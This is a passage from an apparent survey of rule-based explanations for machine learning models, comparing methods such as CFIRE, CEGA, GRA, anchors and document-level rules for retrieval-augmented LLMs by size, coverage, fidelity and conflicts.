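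| Rules for approval | Rules plus conditions | Refused applicants covered | Approved applicants left out | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| high income | 2 | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| high income, no past default | 3 | 15 | 265 | 280 |
| high income; has a guarantor | 4 | 80 | 150 | 230 |
| high income, no past default; has a guarantor | 5 | 15 | 235 | 250 |

If the total number of rules and conditions is capped at two or three, the best set contains only "high income". With a cap of four, it also includes the guarantor rule. If each rule and each condition instead adds a penalty of λ errors, the guarantor rule adds a penalty of 2λ and removes 30 errors, so it is worth including only if λ is below 15. "High income" alone is best when λ is between 15 and 120, and the empty set is best when λ is above 120.

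With a cap, the reader knows in advance how large the set can be, whereas the size under a penalty depends on the data, including the number of rows. For example, with 2,000 applicants in the same proportions, the guarantor rule removes 60 errors, so it is worth adding at any λ below 30 unless the program divides the number of errors by the number of rows.

Interpretable decision sets, a method that Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec introduced in 2016, uses penalties and rewards. It starts with a pool *S* of candidate rules and chooses the subset *R* with the highest score:

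$$\max_{R \subseteq S}\ \sum_{i=1}^{7} \lambda_i f_i(R), \qquad f_1(R) = |S| - |R|, \qquad f_2(R) = L_{\max}|S| - \sum_{A \in R}|A|$$

Here *L*max is the length of the longest candidate. The first term rewards few rules, and the second rewards few conditions in total. Two more reward low overlap, one among rules with the same output and the other among rules with different outputs. The remaining three reward having at least one rule for each output, covering few inputs with a wrong rule, and covering many inputs with at least one right rule.

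The weights λ₁ to λ₇ have no obvious meaning for a user. In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) tried values between 1 and 500 for each weight, in experiments described below. They argue that caps such as "no more than eight rules" are easier to match to an organisation's needs.

Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, use a cap on rules plus conditions:

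$$\min_R\ E(R) \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{A \in R}\big(1 + |A|\big) \le C$$

The error *E*(*R*) counts each approved input that no rule covers, and each refused input once for every rule that covers it. The two sets with 12 conditions use 14 and 18 units of the allowance *C*. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe a software version that replaces the cap with a penalty. The penalty adds a fixed amount for each rule and a further amount for each condition, and the user can set the two separately. They point out that one can train the method on a complex model's predictions, so that the rules describe that model.

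The difficulty is the number of candidates. With *d* yes/no features there are up to 2^*d* − 1 rules, according to *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021). Ten features give 1,023 rules and about nine trillion ways to choose five of them. Column generation avoids listing all the rules:

1. Start with a few candidate rules and solve the selection problem approximately, allowing fractions of a rule.
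2. Use the solution to calculate how much the error would fall if another rule covered each input.
3. Search for a new rule whose benefit exceeds its cost, and add it to the candidates.
4. Repeat until no such rule exists, then choose whole rules from the candidates.

If the search in step 3 is exhaustive, the result also gives a limit on how much better any other rule set could do on the training data. Dash and colleagues' approach had the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on seven of 15 datasets when compared with three other methods. They use an approximate version for large datasets.

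### Pruning and selection

Pruning removes rules or conditions from a set after a program has learned it. If the set contains the approval rule "high income AND no past default", a second approval rule that adds "two years in the job" is unnecessary, because the shorter rule already covers everyone the longer one applies to. RuleCOSI+, for example, adds a rule to its list only if the rule helps on new data (Dedja, Nakano and colleagues, 2022, *BELLATREX*).

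Selection keeps a few rules from a pool of finished ones. Dedja and colleagues describe SIRUS, which takes the rules that occur most often in a random forest and drops those that add nothing to more frequent ones, until it reaches the number the user wants. Their own method, Bellatrex, selects rules for one prediction at a time. It finds the trees whose predictions are closest to that of the whole forest, groups their paths by the features they test, and shows one path from each group. The reader gets a few different reasons for the prediction instead of near-copies of the same rule.

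Finding the smallest set of rules is hard even when the candidates come from a modest sample. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) note in *CFIRE* that it is NP-complete even to decide whether two rules can cover every approved input in a sample without covering any refused one, so there is probably no fast method that always works. Most programs therefore use a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most inputs not yet covered. For a fixed number of rules, this reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

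Selection can't shorten the rules in the pool. If every candidate rule that covers a certain group has six conditions, the final set either includes a six-condition rule for that group or has no rule for it.

### Merging local explanations

Local rules are another source of candidates. Anchors can explain thousands of predictions one by one, and many of the resulting rules will be similar. GLocalX (Setzu et al., 2021) merges similar local rules into fewer, more general ones.

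*Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* (Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2024) introduces CEGA, a method that looks for conditions that often occur together in local explanations. CEGA turns each explanation into a list of its conditions and the output they support, then applies the kind of algorithm used to find products that people often buy together. If two rules have the same output and one contains all the other's conditions, CEGA deletes the longer rule when the shorter one has higher confidence.

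Alkhatib and colleagues compared the methods on 20 datasets, using boosted trees as the black box. CEGA and GLocalX both started from anchors. Averaged over the datasets, the results were:

| | Anchors | GLocalX | CEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 146.5 | 27.0 | 7.5 |
| Fidelity | 91% | 71% | 89% |
| Share of inputs that satisfy at least one rule | 99% | 42% | 99% |

CEGA used about one-twentieth as many rules as Anchors, and its fidelity was two points lower. Low coverage probably explains much of GLocalX's low fidelity. On one breast cancer dataset, its two rules covered almost no test inputs.

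However, a reader might not reach 89% with CEGA's rules. Alkhatib and colleagues combined the rules with naive Bayes to make predictions, and few people would do that calculation by hand.

CEGA's rules also go from the output to the conditions, the reverse of an ordinary explanation rule. In a version that starts from feature scores instead of anchors, one rule for a German credit dataset is that if the model predicts bad credit, the loan is for education, with a confidence of 99.3%. Another rule gives a new car as the purpose, with a confidence of 98.7%. These percentages are shares of the lists of conditions for "bad", not shares of applicants, since the two purposes exclude each other. A list can include a condition that the applicant doesn't meet if not meeting it counted in favour of "good".

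When Alkhatib and colleagues switched this version to ordinary rules, the average number of rules rose from 11.9 to 110.1 and fidelity tended to fall. For the credit data, the 11 strongest rules they show have one condition each in the reversed form and two each in the ordinary form.

CFIRE, the method of Müller and colleagues, produces ordinary rules. For each output of the model, it works like this:

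1. Collect the sampled inputs that receive this output.
2. Run a local explainer on each input and list the features that account for more than 1% of the total importance.
3. Find sets of features that occur together in at least 1% of the lists. Keep a set only if adding any other feature would reduce the number of lists that contain it.
4. For each set, take the inputs whose lists contain it and find the narrowest range of each feature that includes them all. These ranges form a rule. If the rule covers inputs with other outputs, use a decision tree of up to seven levels to split it into narrower rules.
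5. From all these rules, select greedily until the chosen rules cover the inputs from step 1.

Step 3 saves a lot of work by dropping redundant sets. If every list that includes income and past defaults also includes guarantors, CFIRE drops the set of the first two and keeps the set of all three. In a small example with five features and six lists, 19 sets occur in at least half of the lists, but only seven remain after this step. CEGA's software instead limits sets to three features by default, which Müller and colleagues blame for rules that are too general.

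CFIRE was tested on 14 datasets, with 50 neural networks for each. The table shows the F1 score, which combines how often the rules are right with how many inputs they cover, and gives the average number of rules in brackets. Anchors appears twice, once with about the same number of rules as CFIRE and once with as many as it needs to reach its maximum coverage.

| Dataset | CFIRE | CEGA | Anchors, limited | Anchors, unlimited |
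|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 0.93 (4.4) | 0.09 (2.2) | 0.71 (4.1) | 0.90 (5.6) |
| Home-equity credit | 0.86 (14.0) | 0.20 (4.0) | 0.56 (14.0) | 0.89 (68.5) |
| Breast cancer | 0.88 (3.3) | 0.57 (25.3) | 0.70 (3.3) | 0.93 (12.9) |
| Radar signals | 0.75 (4.6) | 0.53 (67.3) | 0.33 (4.6) | 0.81 (15.9) |
| Spam | 0.87 (9.2) | 0.29 (8.4) | 0.45 (8.7) | 0.76 (21.7) |

Without a limit on the number of rules, Anchors scored higher than CFIRE on eight of the 14 datasets, but usually with many more rules. On the credit data, it scored 0.03 higher with nearly five times as many rules. Limiting Anchors to CFIRE's number of rules often left at least one output without any rule. In 564 of the 700 cases, the limited set either had this gap or was no better than chance, compared with 13 cases for CFIRE.

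CEGA did far worse here than in its own paper, where it scored 0.86 on blood donation with four rules and 0.90 on spam with eight. The two studies explained different kinds of model and used different settings, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that a method's results on one type of model may not carry over to another.

The choice of local explainer also affects the number of rules. On the credit data, CFIRE averaged 23.3 rules with KernelSHAP and 8.4 with LIME, with the same F1 score of 0.87. By default, CFIRE tries several explainers and keeps the most accurate result, so it can return a larger set for a very small gain in accuracy. A user who wants a short description should compare size as well as accuracy.

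Both studies measure complexity by the number of rules, which doesn't account for their length. In one blood donation example, CFIRE gives two rules with three conditions in total, while Anchors gives five rules with eight conditions.

### High coverage with few short rules

Antony and colleagues (2026) address a different concern, that small rule sets often apply to few people. Their rules predict the recorded outcomes in a dataset rather than a model's outputs, but a set that describes a model can have the same problem. They take candidate rules from boosted trees, discard those that are too long or not accurate enough, and search for the set with the highest coverage, subject to limits on the number of rules and the overlap between any two.

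Their main algorithm, GRA, repeatedly picks the rule with the highest coverage and removes candidates that overlap with it too much. They compared GRA with interpretable decision sets (IDS), DefragTrees and RIPPER on 12 datasets. DefragTrees merges regions of a tree-based model, and RIPPER learns rules one at a time from data.

| Average over 12 datasets | GRA | IDS | DefragTrees | RIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
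| Accuracy | 85% | 82% | 76% | 80% |
| Coverage | 97% | 35% | 90% | 31% |
| Conditions in the longest rule | 4 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Number of rules | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

DefragTrees has the fewest rules, but its longest rule has ten conditions on average, more than twice as many as GRA's. GRA and IDS are almost the same in size and accuracy, but GRA's rules apply to nearly three times as many inputs.

On census income data, GRA and IDS each produced nine rules with at most four conditions. GRA's rules covered 90% of the test inputs, and IDS's covered 6%. GRA's accuracy was 82% and IDS's was 81%. IDS was nearly as accurate because its default output was usually right for the other 94% of inputs. Someone who asks why they received the default output learns only that none of the nine rules applied to them.

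Antony and colleagues used 145,028 records to build rules that screen for dementia from the results of cognitive tests. GRA produced 11 rules of at most four conditions, which were as accurate as a random forest, at 87%. Its rule sets for this task and a related one used at least 18% fewer features than those from DefragTrees. The number of features may matter more to a patient than the number of conditions, since each new feature can require another test, while a second condition on the same feature does not.

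### Long rules for graph models

Rules can stay long even when the size of the set is capped. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) explain a model that assigns scientific papers to topics. Citations link the papers in a network, and the model uses the words in each paper and in papers up to two links away.

The AXSGC method first finds an abductive explanation for each paper, which is a minimal set of words in particular papers that guarantees the model's output. It then records which words appear in the explanation and how many links away they are, and trains a decision tree on these records to imitate the model. Each path through the tree becomes a rule. The experiments compared AXSGC with LogicXGNN, another rule-based method for graph models, and limited both to trees with 12 levels. Cora, Citeseer and PubMed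 are citation networks, and BAShapes is an artificial network.

| Dataset | AXSGC: fidelity | Rules | Average length | LogicXGNN: fidelity | Rules | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 100% | 6 | 2.50 | 100% | 4 | 1.75 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 8.05 | 78.6% | 318 | 9.41 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 9.49 | 76.6% | 445 | 9.64 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 4.21 | 69.7% | 153 | 7.62 |

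AXSGC greatly reduced the number of rules on the citation networks, but the average rule on Cora and Citeseer still has between eight and ten conditions. Multiplying the number of rules by their average length gives about 620 conditions for Cora and 683 for Citeseer. Cavalcante and Rocha call such rule sets compact. That is fair compared with the roughly 4,290 conditions from LogicXGNN on Citeseer, but 683 conditions are still more than most people would read.

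The tree probably needs long paths because each word appears in few explanations. Most papers lack most of the words tested, so a path can contain a long series of conditions that each require a word to be absent.

A reader could limit a large set of rules to the broadest ones. AXSGC's ten broadest rules cover 79.8% of the papers in Cora and 85.5% in Citeseer, compared with 34.6% and 20.4% for LogicXGNN.

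Readers can't check the conditions just by looking at a paper. A word counts only if it is part of the abductive explanation, so they must first run the model and explain its output. Since the explanation depends on the output, the conditions may already reveal the topic the rule is supposed to predict, which could account for part of the high fidelity.

### Conflicting rules, redundant conditions and defaults

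Short rules are more likely to conflict. Suppose each rule can have only one condition, and the loan set contains the rules "IF high income THEN the model approves" and "IF past default THEN the model refuses". The 150 high-income applicants with a past default satisfy both conditions. The model approves 85 of them and refuses 65, so neither rule is reliable for this group.

Adding "no past default" to the approval rule removes the conflict but makes the rule one condition longer. Keeping the short rules and giving refusal priority whenever both apply produces exactly the same outputs. This tie-breaking instruction replaces the extra condition, but a count of conditions does not include it. An ordered list also has uncounted conditions, since its third rule applies only to inputs that satisfy neither of the first two.

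Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, call this kind of conflict negative overlap and consider it the most worrying fault of rule sets. Without it, any rule that applies guarantees the set's output. If two rules conflict, neither guarantees the output on its own, and working out what does can be too hard to do by hand.

The two CFIRE rules for blood donation have this fault. One predicts no donation if the amount given so far is between 250 and 4,250. The other predicts a donation if the amount is between 1,250 and 8,500 and the recency (the time since the last donation) is between 1 and 4. A donor with an amount of 2,000 and a recency of 3 satisfies both, and CFIRE follows whichever rule was more accurate. A donor with an amount of 5,000 and a recency of 10 satisfies neither.

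Siala and colleagues find conflicts with a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that meet a list of logical requirements. For each pair of rules with different outputs, the solver searches for a possible input that satisfies the conditions of both. The user can add known facts, such as that nobody under 18 has a salary, so that the solver ignores inputs that cannot occur. Siala and colleagues found that well-known software for learning rules produces sets with one or more of the faults they studied, and that anchors can also conflict.

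A high precision threshold limits how often this happens. If two rules with different outputs apply to the same input, the model's output makes that input an exception to at least one of them. When both rules have a precision of at least τ on the same distribution, it follows that

$$\Pr(\text{both rules apply}) \le (1-\tau)\big(\text{coverage}(A) + \text{coverage}(B)\big)$$

If two rules make different predictions and each covers 20% of inputs, at most 2% of inputs can satisfy both when the minimum precision τ is 0.95, and at most 8% when τ is 0.80. Rules that are always right never conflict. Anchors may exceed the limit on real data, because the program measures each anchor's precision on altered versions of a different input.

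Redundant conditions make a rule longer without changing what the set does. Siala and colleagues give an example of a rule with five conditions, two of them redundant: the person has a salary, is over ten years old and weighs more than 80, the colour is blue and the size is not 140. The condition on age is redundant because anyone with a salary is at least 18. The condition on size is redundant because another rule already gives the same output to everyone who has a salary and a size of 140, so removing the condition adds only people whom that rule covers.

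Finding a redundant condition like the one on size requires checking the whole set of rules, because the condition affects which inputs its own rule covers. A program should also repeat the check after each removal, because two rules can each be redundant because of the other, and deleting both would leave some inputs uncovered.

The solver can also show whether any possible input reaches the default rule, but not how many people this affects. That requires measuring coverage on real data.

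### What to report besides average length

The average length of a set's rules can mislead when a few rules cover most inputs. Suppose one rule with two conditions covers 90% of inputs, and nine rules with ten conditions each cover the rest without overlapping. The average rule has 9.2 conditions, but averaged over inputs, the rule that applies has 2.8. The second figure is closer to the length of the explanation most people will get for their own case, while the first matters more to an auditor who has to read every rule.

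A fuller report for the loan set from the start of this section, with refusal as the default, would look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rules | 2 |
| Total conditions | 3 |
| Conditions in the longest rule | 2 |
| Different features | 3 |
| Inputs that satisfy at least one rule | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |
| Inputs that satisfy rules with different outputs | 0 |
| Fidelity where a rule applies | 265 of 280 (94.6%) |
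| Fidelity where the default applies | 485 of 720 (67.4%) |
| Overall fidelity | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |

The average length is only 1.5 conditions, but the default decides almost three-quarters of the cases and is wrong in about a third of those. To improve this set, the bank should look for another rule that covers some of the 235 approved applicants whom the default refuses. Shortening the two existing rules would do little for these applicants.

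## Rules whose conditions are words, documents or visual concepts

A loan application already has columns, so a rule can use conditions such as "high income". For a review, a batch of search results or a photograph, someone has to decide what counts as a condition. Common choices are a word, a document or a visual concept such as a harbour. A program can then test a rule by keeping the items it names, removing others and running the model again. How the program removes items affects which conditions the rule includes and how many it needs.

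### Words that only work together

Neither "not" nor "bad" points to a positive review on its own, but together they can. Take the sentence "The service is not bad" and a model that calls it positive, but calls the text negative if only one of the two words is left. The precision of each rule then depends on what the model does with a text that has neither word. If each word outside the rule has a one-half chance of staying in the text, the precisions are:

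| Words in the rule | Model calls a text with neither word negative | Model calls a text with neither word positive |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25% | 50% |
| not | 50% | 50% |
| bad | 50% | 50% |
| not, bad | 100% | 100% |

For both models, a one-word rule is right only half the time, and adding the second word makes it always right. A search that adds one condition at a time can easily find the two-word rule for the first model, because either word alone doubles the precision of the empty rule. The search has trouble with the second model, as it does with the exclusive-or in the loan example, because neither word seems to help until both are in the rule.

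*A Sea of Words*, by Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, gives a longer anchor of this sort for a restaurant review that praises the food and calls the service "not bad" and the prices "fine". Its four conditions are that a review contains the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". The anchor has a precision of 97%, measured on altered copies of that one review, and a coverage of 12%, which is the share of all reviews that contain the four words. A review saying that the food is not great and the service is bad, though the prices are fine, also meets all four conditions, but a reader can't tell from the 97% how the model will classify it.

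### Which words the shortest anchor contains

Lopardo and colleagues work out which words an anchor should contain for models simple enough that the right answer is known. They use the exhaustive search and random placeholders described earlier. These models use weighted word counts and give the placeholder no weight, so each word outside the rule is effectively deleted half the time.

Suppose a model classifies a review as positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the shortest anchor contains both words. Repeating a word changes the result because the program keeps or deletes each occurrence separately. If "very" occurs *m* times, the one-word rule "good" has precision 1 − 2^(−*m*), which is the probability that at least one "very" survives.

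| Occurrences of "very" | Precision of the rule "good" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 93.8% |
| 5 | 96.9% |

When "very" occurs five times, "good" alone passes the 95% threshold, so "very" drops out of the rule even though the model still requires it. Lopardo and colleagues ran the released Anchors code 100 times each on a review with four occurrences of "very" and one with five, and the word usually disappeared from the rule at five. Someone who applies the rule to a review that contains "good" but not "very" will get the wrong answer. LIME's sampler deletes all occurrences of a word together, so with it the precision of "good" would stay at 50% however often "very" occurs, and the rule would keep both words.

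When the model requires more words, a rule's precision is the product of these survival probabilities over the required words it leaves out. If two required words occur five times each, leaving out both gives a precision of 93.8%, so the rule has to keep one of them. The shortest anchor keeps the words that occur least often, which may not be the ones a reader would consider most important.

Many text models add up a contribution from each word and predict "positive" if the total is above zero. If the contributions in a review are +5 for "great", +3 for "tasty", +2 for "fine" and −7 for "slow", the total is 3 and the model predicts "positive".

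| Words in the rule | Precision |
|---|---|
| none | 56.3% |
| fine | 62.5% |
| great | 75% |
| tasty | 75% |
| great, fine | 75% |
| tasty, fine | 75% |
| great, tasty | 100% |

Only "great" and "tasty" together outweigh "slow" whatever happens to "fine", so they form the shortest anchor. Lopardo and colleagues derive the general pattern from an approximation that works well for long texts:

$$\text{precision}(A) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \mu = \lambda_0 + \tfrac12\sum_j c_j(m_j + a_j), \qquad \sigma^2 = \tfrac14\sum_j c_j^2\,(m_j - a_j)$$

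Here *c*ⱼ is the contribution of one occurrence of word *j*, *m*ⱼ is how often the word occurs in the text, *a*ⱼ is how many of those occurrences the rule fixes, λ₀ is a constant in the model, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fixing a word with a positive contribution raises the average total μ and reduces the spread σ, more so for larger contributions. Under a mild condition on λ₀, the anchor therefore includes words in order of contribution, largest first, until it passes the threshold, and it never includes a word that counts against the prediction.

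A word's contribution is the model's weight for it multiplied by a factor that is larger for rarer words. In a collection of 1,000 documents, a word in ten of them has a factor of about 5.5, while a word in 500 has a factor of about 1.7. The rarer word can therefore enter the rule first even if the common word has three times the weight. Favoring rare words keeps the rule short, but fewer other documents will satisfy it.

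Lopardo and colleagues tested the prediction with logistic regression models on three sets of reviews. They compared real anchors with the same number of top-ranked words. In the table, 1 means the two lists are identical and 0 means they share no words.

| Reviews | All positive predictions | Model's confidence below 0.85 | Model's confidence below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
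| Yelp | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The match is weakest when the model is confident. Many short rules then pass the threshold, and the released code picks one of them more or less at random. A one-word anchor for a confident prediction may therefore be a word that matters less than several others in the text. Neural networks gave similar results when the ranking used the model's sensitivity to each word instead of a fixed weight. Because of sampling error, an anchor can even include words that the model ignores, although Lopardo and colleagues prove that this can't happen when precision is calculated exactly.

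### Documents given to a language model

Some chatbots look up documents before they answer and add them to the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) uses these documents as rule conditions. An example of a retention rule is "IF the model receives documents 2 and 4 THEN its answer contradicts the medical evidence". An omission rule states what happens whenever the model does not receive certain documents. The user chooses which output to explain and supplies a test for it, which can be another language model that judges the answers.

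These rules allow no exceptions. If *D* is the set of retrieved documents and *S* is the set named in a retention rule, the rule is valid only if

$$\text{for every } T \text{ with } S \subseteq T \subseteq D: \quad \text{the answer given } T \text{ passes the test}$$

With *n* documents and *k* conditions, there are 2^(*n*−*k*) such sets *T*. For ten documents, this gives:

| Documents named in the rule | Sets on which the rule must hold |
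|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 512 |
| 2 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 |

A two-condition rule is much stronger than a five-condition rule because it must hold for eight times as many combinations. The guarantee covers only the documents retrieved for this question, so the rule may fail if the database later returns an eleventh document.

In one scenario from Rorseth and colleagues, a medical chatbot retrieves five documents and plays down the benefits of pulmonary rehabilitation for Long COVID. The shortest valid rule for this answer contains only documents 2 and 4. When both are present, the chatbot gives the bad answer in all eight combinations with the other three documents. Neither document alone produces it reliably, so a search for a single faulty document would have missed this rule.

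The search starts with all the documents and removes them, the opposite direction from Anchors:

1. Give the model all the documents and test the answer. If it fails, no retention rule is valid and the search ends after one call.
2. Test each set with one document fewer. A set is a valid rule if its own answer passes and every set with one more document is already a valid rule.
3. If a set fails, skip all its subsets, since any rule based on one of them would also have to hold for the failed set.
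4. Continue with smaller sets until no valid ones remain, and report the rules from which no document can be dropped.

With four documents, a failure on the set of documents 1, 2 and 3 rules out seven smaller sets, almost half of the 16 possible sets. A second version of the search looks for retention and omission rules in the same pass, but it can skip a set only when both kinds of rule have failed there.

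Rorseth and colleagues tested the search on 50 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each need facts from two documents. The other documents were distractors, and they instructed the model to reply "N/A" if the documents didn't contain the answer. If a model followed these instructions perfectly, finding every retention rule for a correct answer among ten documents would take 258 calls, and finding every omission rule for an incorrect answer would take 769. With GPT-5 mini, the searches took about 500 and 250 calls. The model often answered correctly from its training without one or both of the necessary documents, so more retention rules and fewer omission rules held than expected.

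The same thing happened with five documents per question and three models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The search found nearly all the retention rules that the dataset's labels predicted, but also many others. Some of the extra rules arose because the dataset labels useful documents as distractors. For example, one question asks whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first, and some documents labeled as distractors mention Beastie Boys songs from before The Shins existed. An unexpected rule of this sort correctly describes what the model does with those documents, so it isn't a mistake in the explanation.

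The shortest rule is misleading when the model always answers correctly from memory. The natural explanation would be the rule with no conditions, meaning that the documents make no difference. But the program returns "N/A" without calling the model when there are no documents, so this rule can never be valid for a correct answer. Instead, each of the ten documents gets its own one-condition rule, even if none of them mentions the subject. It therefore helps to also ask the model the question directly, without documents.

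Random variation in the answers can also lengthen the rules. Suppose the model answers correctly 99% of the time when it has both necessary documents. The chance that it answers correctly on all 256 sets covered by the two-condition rule is only about 8%, compared with 72% for the 32 sets covered by a five-condition rule. A search that tests each set once would usually reject the two-condition rule and might accept longer ones. In their experiments with five documents, Rorseth and colleagues drew up to ten answers per set and took a majority vote, which made little difference. A two-condition rule covers only eight sets there, so rare errors are less likely to make the search reject it.

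They consider ten documents a practical limit. For larger collections, they suggest testing groups of documents, discarding groups that appear in no short rule, and splitting the rest. In a scenario with 50 documents containing malicious instructions, this method finds a pair that always triggers the unwanted output in at most 78 calls. An exact two-condition rule for 50 documents would have to hold on about 281 trillion sets. The pair is therefore a good lead for an investigator, but it lacks the guarantee that the smaller searches provide.

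### Visual concepts

A rule that fixes thousands of an image's pixel values explains little to a reader. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) instead use concepts such as "harbour" and "forest". Their abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the model's prediction when their method erases all the other concepts in a fixed vocabulary. A single concept can be enough, such as "harbour" for some photographs of ships or "forest" for some photographs of deer.

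The program doesn't edit the picture. It works on the list of numbers that the model computes from the image just before its final decision:

1. Turn each concept into a direction. The program feeds captions such as "a photo of a harbour" to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and averages the results.
2. Translate the vision model's numbers into CLIP's space with a linear map learned from training images.
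3. Erase every concept outside the candidate explanation.
4. Translate the result back and run the last part of the vision model to see whether the prediction is the same.

Erasing one concept can change an image's scores for others. Suppose the image is the point (2, 1), the direction for "sea" is (1, 0) and the direction for "harbour" is (0.6, 0.8). The image scores 2 on both concepts. Setting the first coordinate to zero erases "sea", but it also cuts the score for "harbour" from 2 to 0.8. Ortho, the method that Canizales and colleagues propose, makes the smallest change that removes "sea" and keeps the other score unchanged. It moves the image to (0, 2.5), where "sea" scores 0 and "harbour" still scores 2. This point is further from the original than (0, 1) is, and it may not correspond to any real photograph.

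They compare Ortho with two earlier methods. SPLiCE rewrites the image as a sum of a few concepts and drops the unwanted ones. Even without dropping any concepts, the rewriting often changed the predictions of the VGG19 network, so they didn't use SPLiCE there. LEACE learns a transformation that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the erased concept. It was so slow that it found no abductive explanations within the time and search-depth limits for the four image sets in their main results.

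An exact guarantee would require the prediction to stay the same for every combination of the remaining concepts. With 300 concepts and ten in the explanation, that is 2²⁹⁰ combinations. Canizales and colleagues check only the combination in which all the remaining concepts are erased. They assume that if the model keeps its original prediction in that case, restoring a concept never changes it. They tested this assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time. Across eight sets of images, the prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the checks, and the figure was below 80% for five of the sets. The explanations are therefore closer to rules with some exceptions than to the exact rules that the word "abductive" suggests, and they might need more conditions to pass a complete check.

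Canizales and colleagues found that explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than those with three or more. They measured this coverage among images that the model treats in the same way, such as all the ships it recognises correctly. In most cases, ten or fewer explanations covered all the images. This is useful because the full list of explanations can be very long. For images of lakes that one model mistook for pasture, one of the searches found an average of more than 10,000 abductive explanations per image.

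They conclude that searching for large explanations is unnecessary. This result is partly due to how they count coverage. An explanation counts for an image only if no concept can be dropped from it there, so a three-concept set isn't counted on images where two of its concepts are enough. Each concept must also have the same sign, present or absent, in every image the explanation covers, and longer explanations have more signs to match. One of the three search methods also stopped at two concepts. The result supports showing short explanations first, but it doesn't show that longer ones are unimportant for the images they cover.

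### Features inside a language model

Rules can also describe a small part of a model instead of its final output. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a language model's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at texts that activate it strongly. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) instead derives rules from the model's weights. It studies the attention layers of GPT-2 small, an early language model, which carry information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to the current one.

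The basic rule, a skip-gram, has two conditions: one token occurs somewhere earlier, and another is the current token. For example, one feature in the first layer becomes active when "If" comes earlier and the current word is "then". That single pair explains most of what the feature does. Other features respond to many pairs and are described by a list of skip-grams joined by OR. Most features need around 100 skip-grams.

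Adding a pair to such a list makes it cover more texts, whereas adding a condition to a rule narrows it. The longer list catches more of the cases in which the feature is active, but each new pair may also bring in texts where the feature is inactive. Friedman and colleagues found that descriptions improved as they added pairs. Descriptions of features in later layers needed more pairs and still fitted less well. Choosing pairs by their measured effect on a small set of texts, rather than by the size of the weights, caught more cases with fewer pairs but lowered precision somewhat.

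Some features need a third condition, that a certain token, called a distractor, is absent. A feature that promotes "English" after a Canadian city and "speaks" should stay inactive if the city is Montreal. A list of strongly activating texts can't reveal this, since it contains only cases where nothing suppressed the feature. Distractors seem to be common, though Friedman and colleagues give different figures in different places: over a quarter of first-layer features, over a third, and a majority of skip-gram features. Texts containing both the pair and the distractor tended to activate the feature less.

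The extra condition probably raises precision only modestly for most features, because few of the texts with the pair also contain the distractor. If 5% of them do, adding "and no distractor" can raise precision by at most five percentage points. The condition matters much more to someone who wants to know what the model does with Montreal. For a few features, no list of present and absent tokens is enough, because the feature responds to whether one pattern occurs more often than another.

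The test data probably make all these rules look more precise than they are in ordinary text. Friedman and colleagues used equal numbers of texts that activated a feature very strongly and texts that didn't activate it at all. On such a balanced sample, a rule that catches 90% of the active cases and wrongly includes 1% of the inactive ones has a precision of about 99%. If the feature is active on only one token in 1,000, the same rule's precision in ordinary text is about 8%.

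*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) instead uses a language model to write the rule. The model receives 30 tokens that belong to a set and 30 that don't, and writes a description of at most 20 words, such as "starts with b". In a separate query, it uses only the description to pick out which new tokens fit. This tests whether the wording is clear enough to apply. The paper acknowledges that its samples don't reflect the true proportions of tokens and so favour broad rules. The 20-word limit also controls rule length only loosely, because a description can contain one condition, as in "starts with b", or several.

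### Is a concept as clear as a column?

Two people and the program will all get the same answer when they check whether an applicant earns more than $52,000. Checking whether a word or document is present is nearly as easy. A condition such as "contains the concept stripe" is less clear, because the reader looks for stripes in the picture while the program measures a direction in the model's internal numbers.

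The concepts in an explanation can seem unrelated to the images it covers. Among the explanations that covered the most images, Canizales and colleagues found "fairy" for satellite pictures of crops, and "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea" for ships. They treat such concepts as possible signs that the model relies on irrelevant features. That may be right, but the direction labelled "sausage" could also represent a shape or colour that ships and sausages share.

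Erasing a concept may not remove what its name suggests, either. In one check, Canizales and colleagues chose images with wheels and measured "wheels" with a separate detector, trained on images that people had labelled. The score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when they erased "wheels" and to 0.84 when they erased "ears" instead, so much of the drop was not specific to wheels. If the prediction stays the same after "wheels" is erased, the model may still be using wheels.

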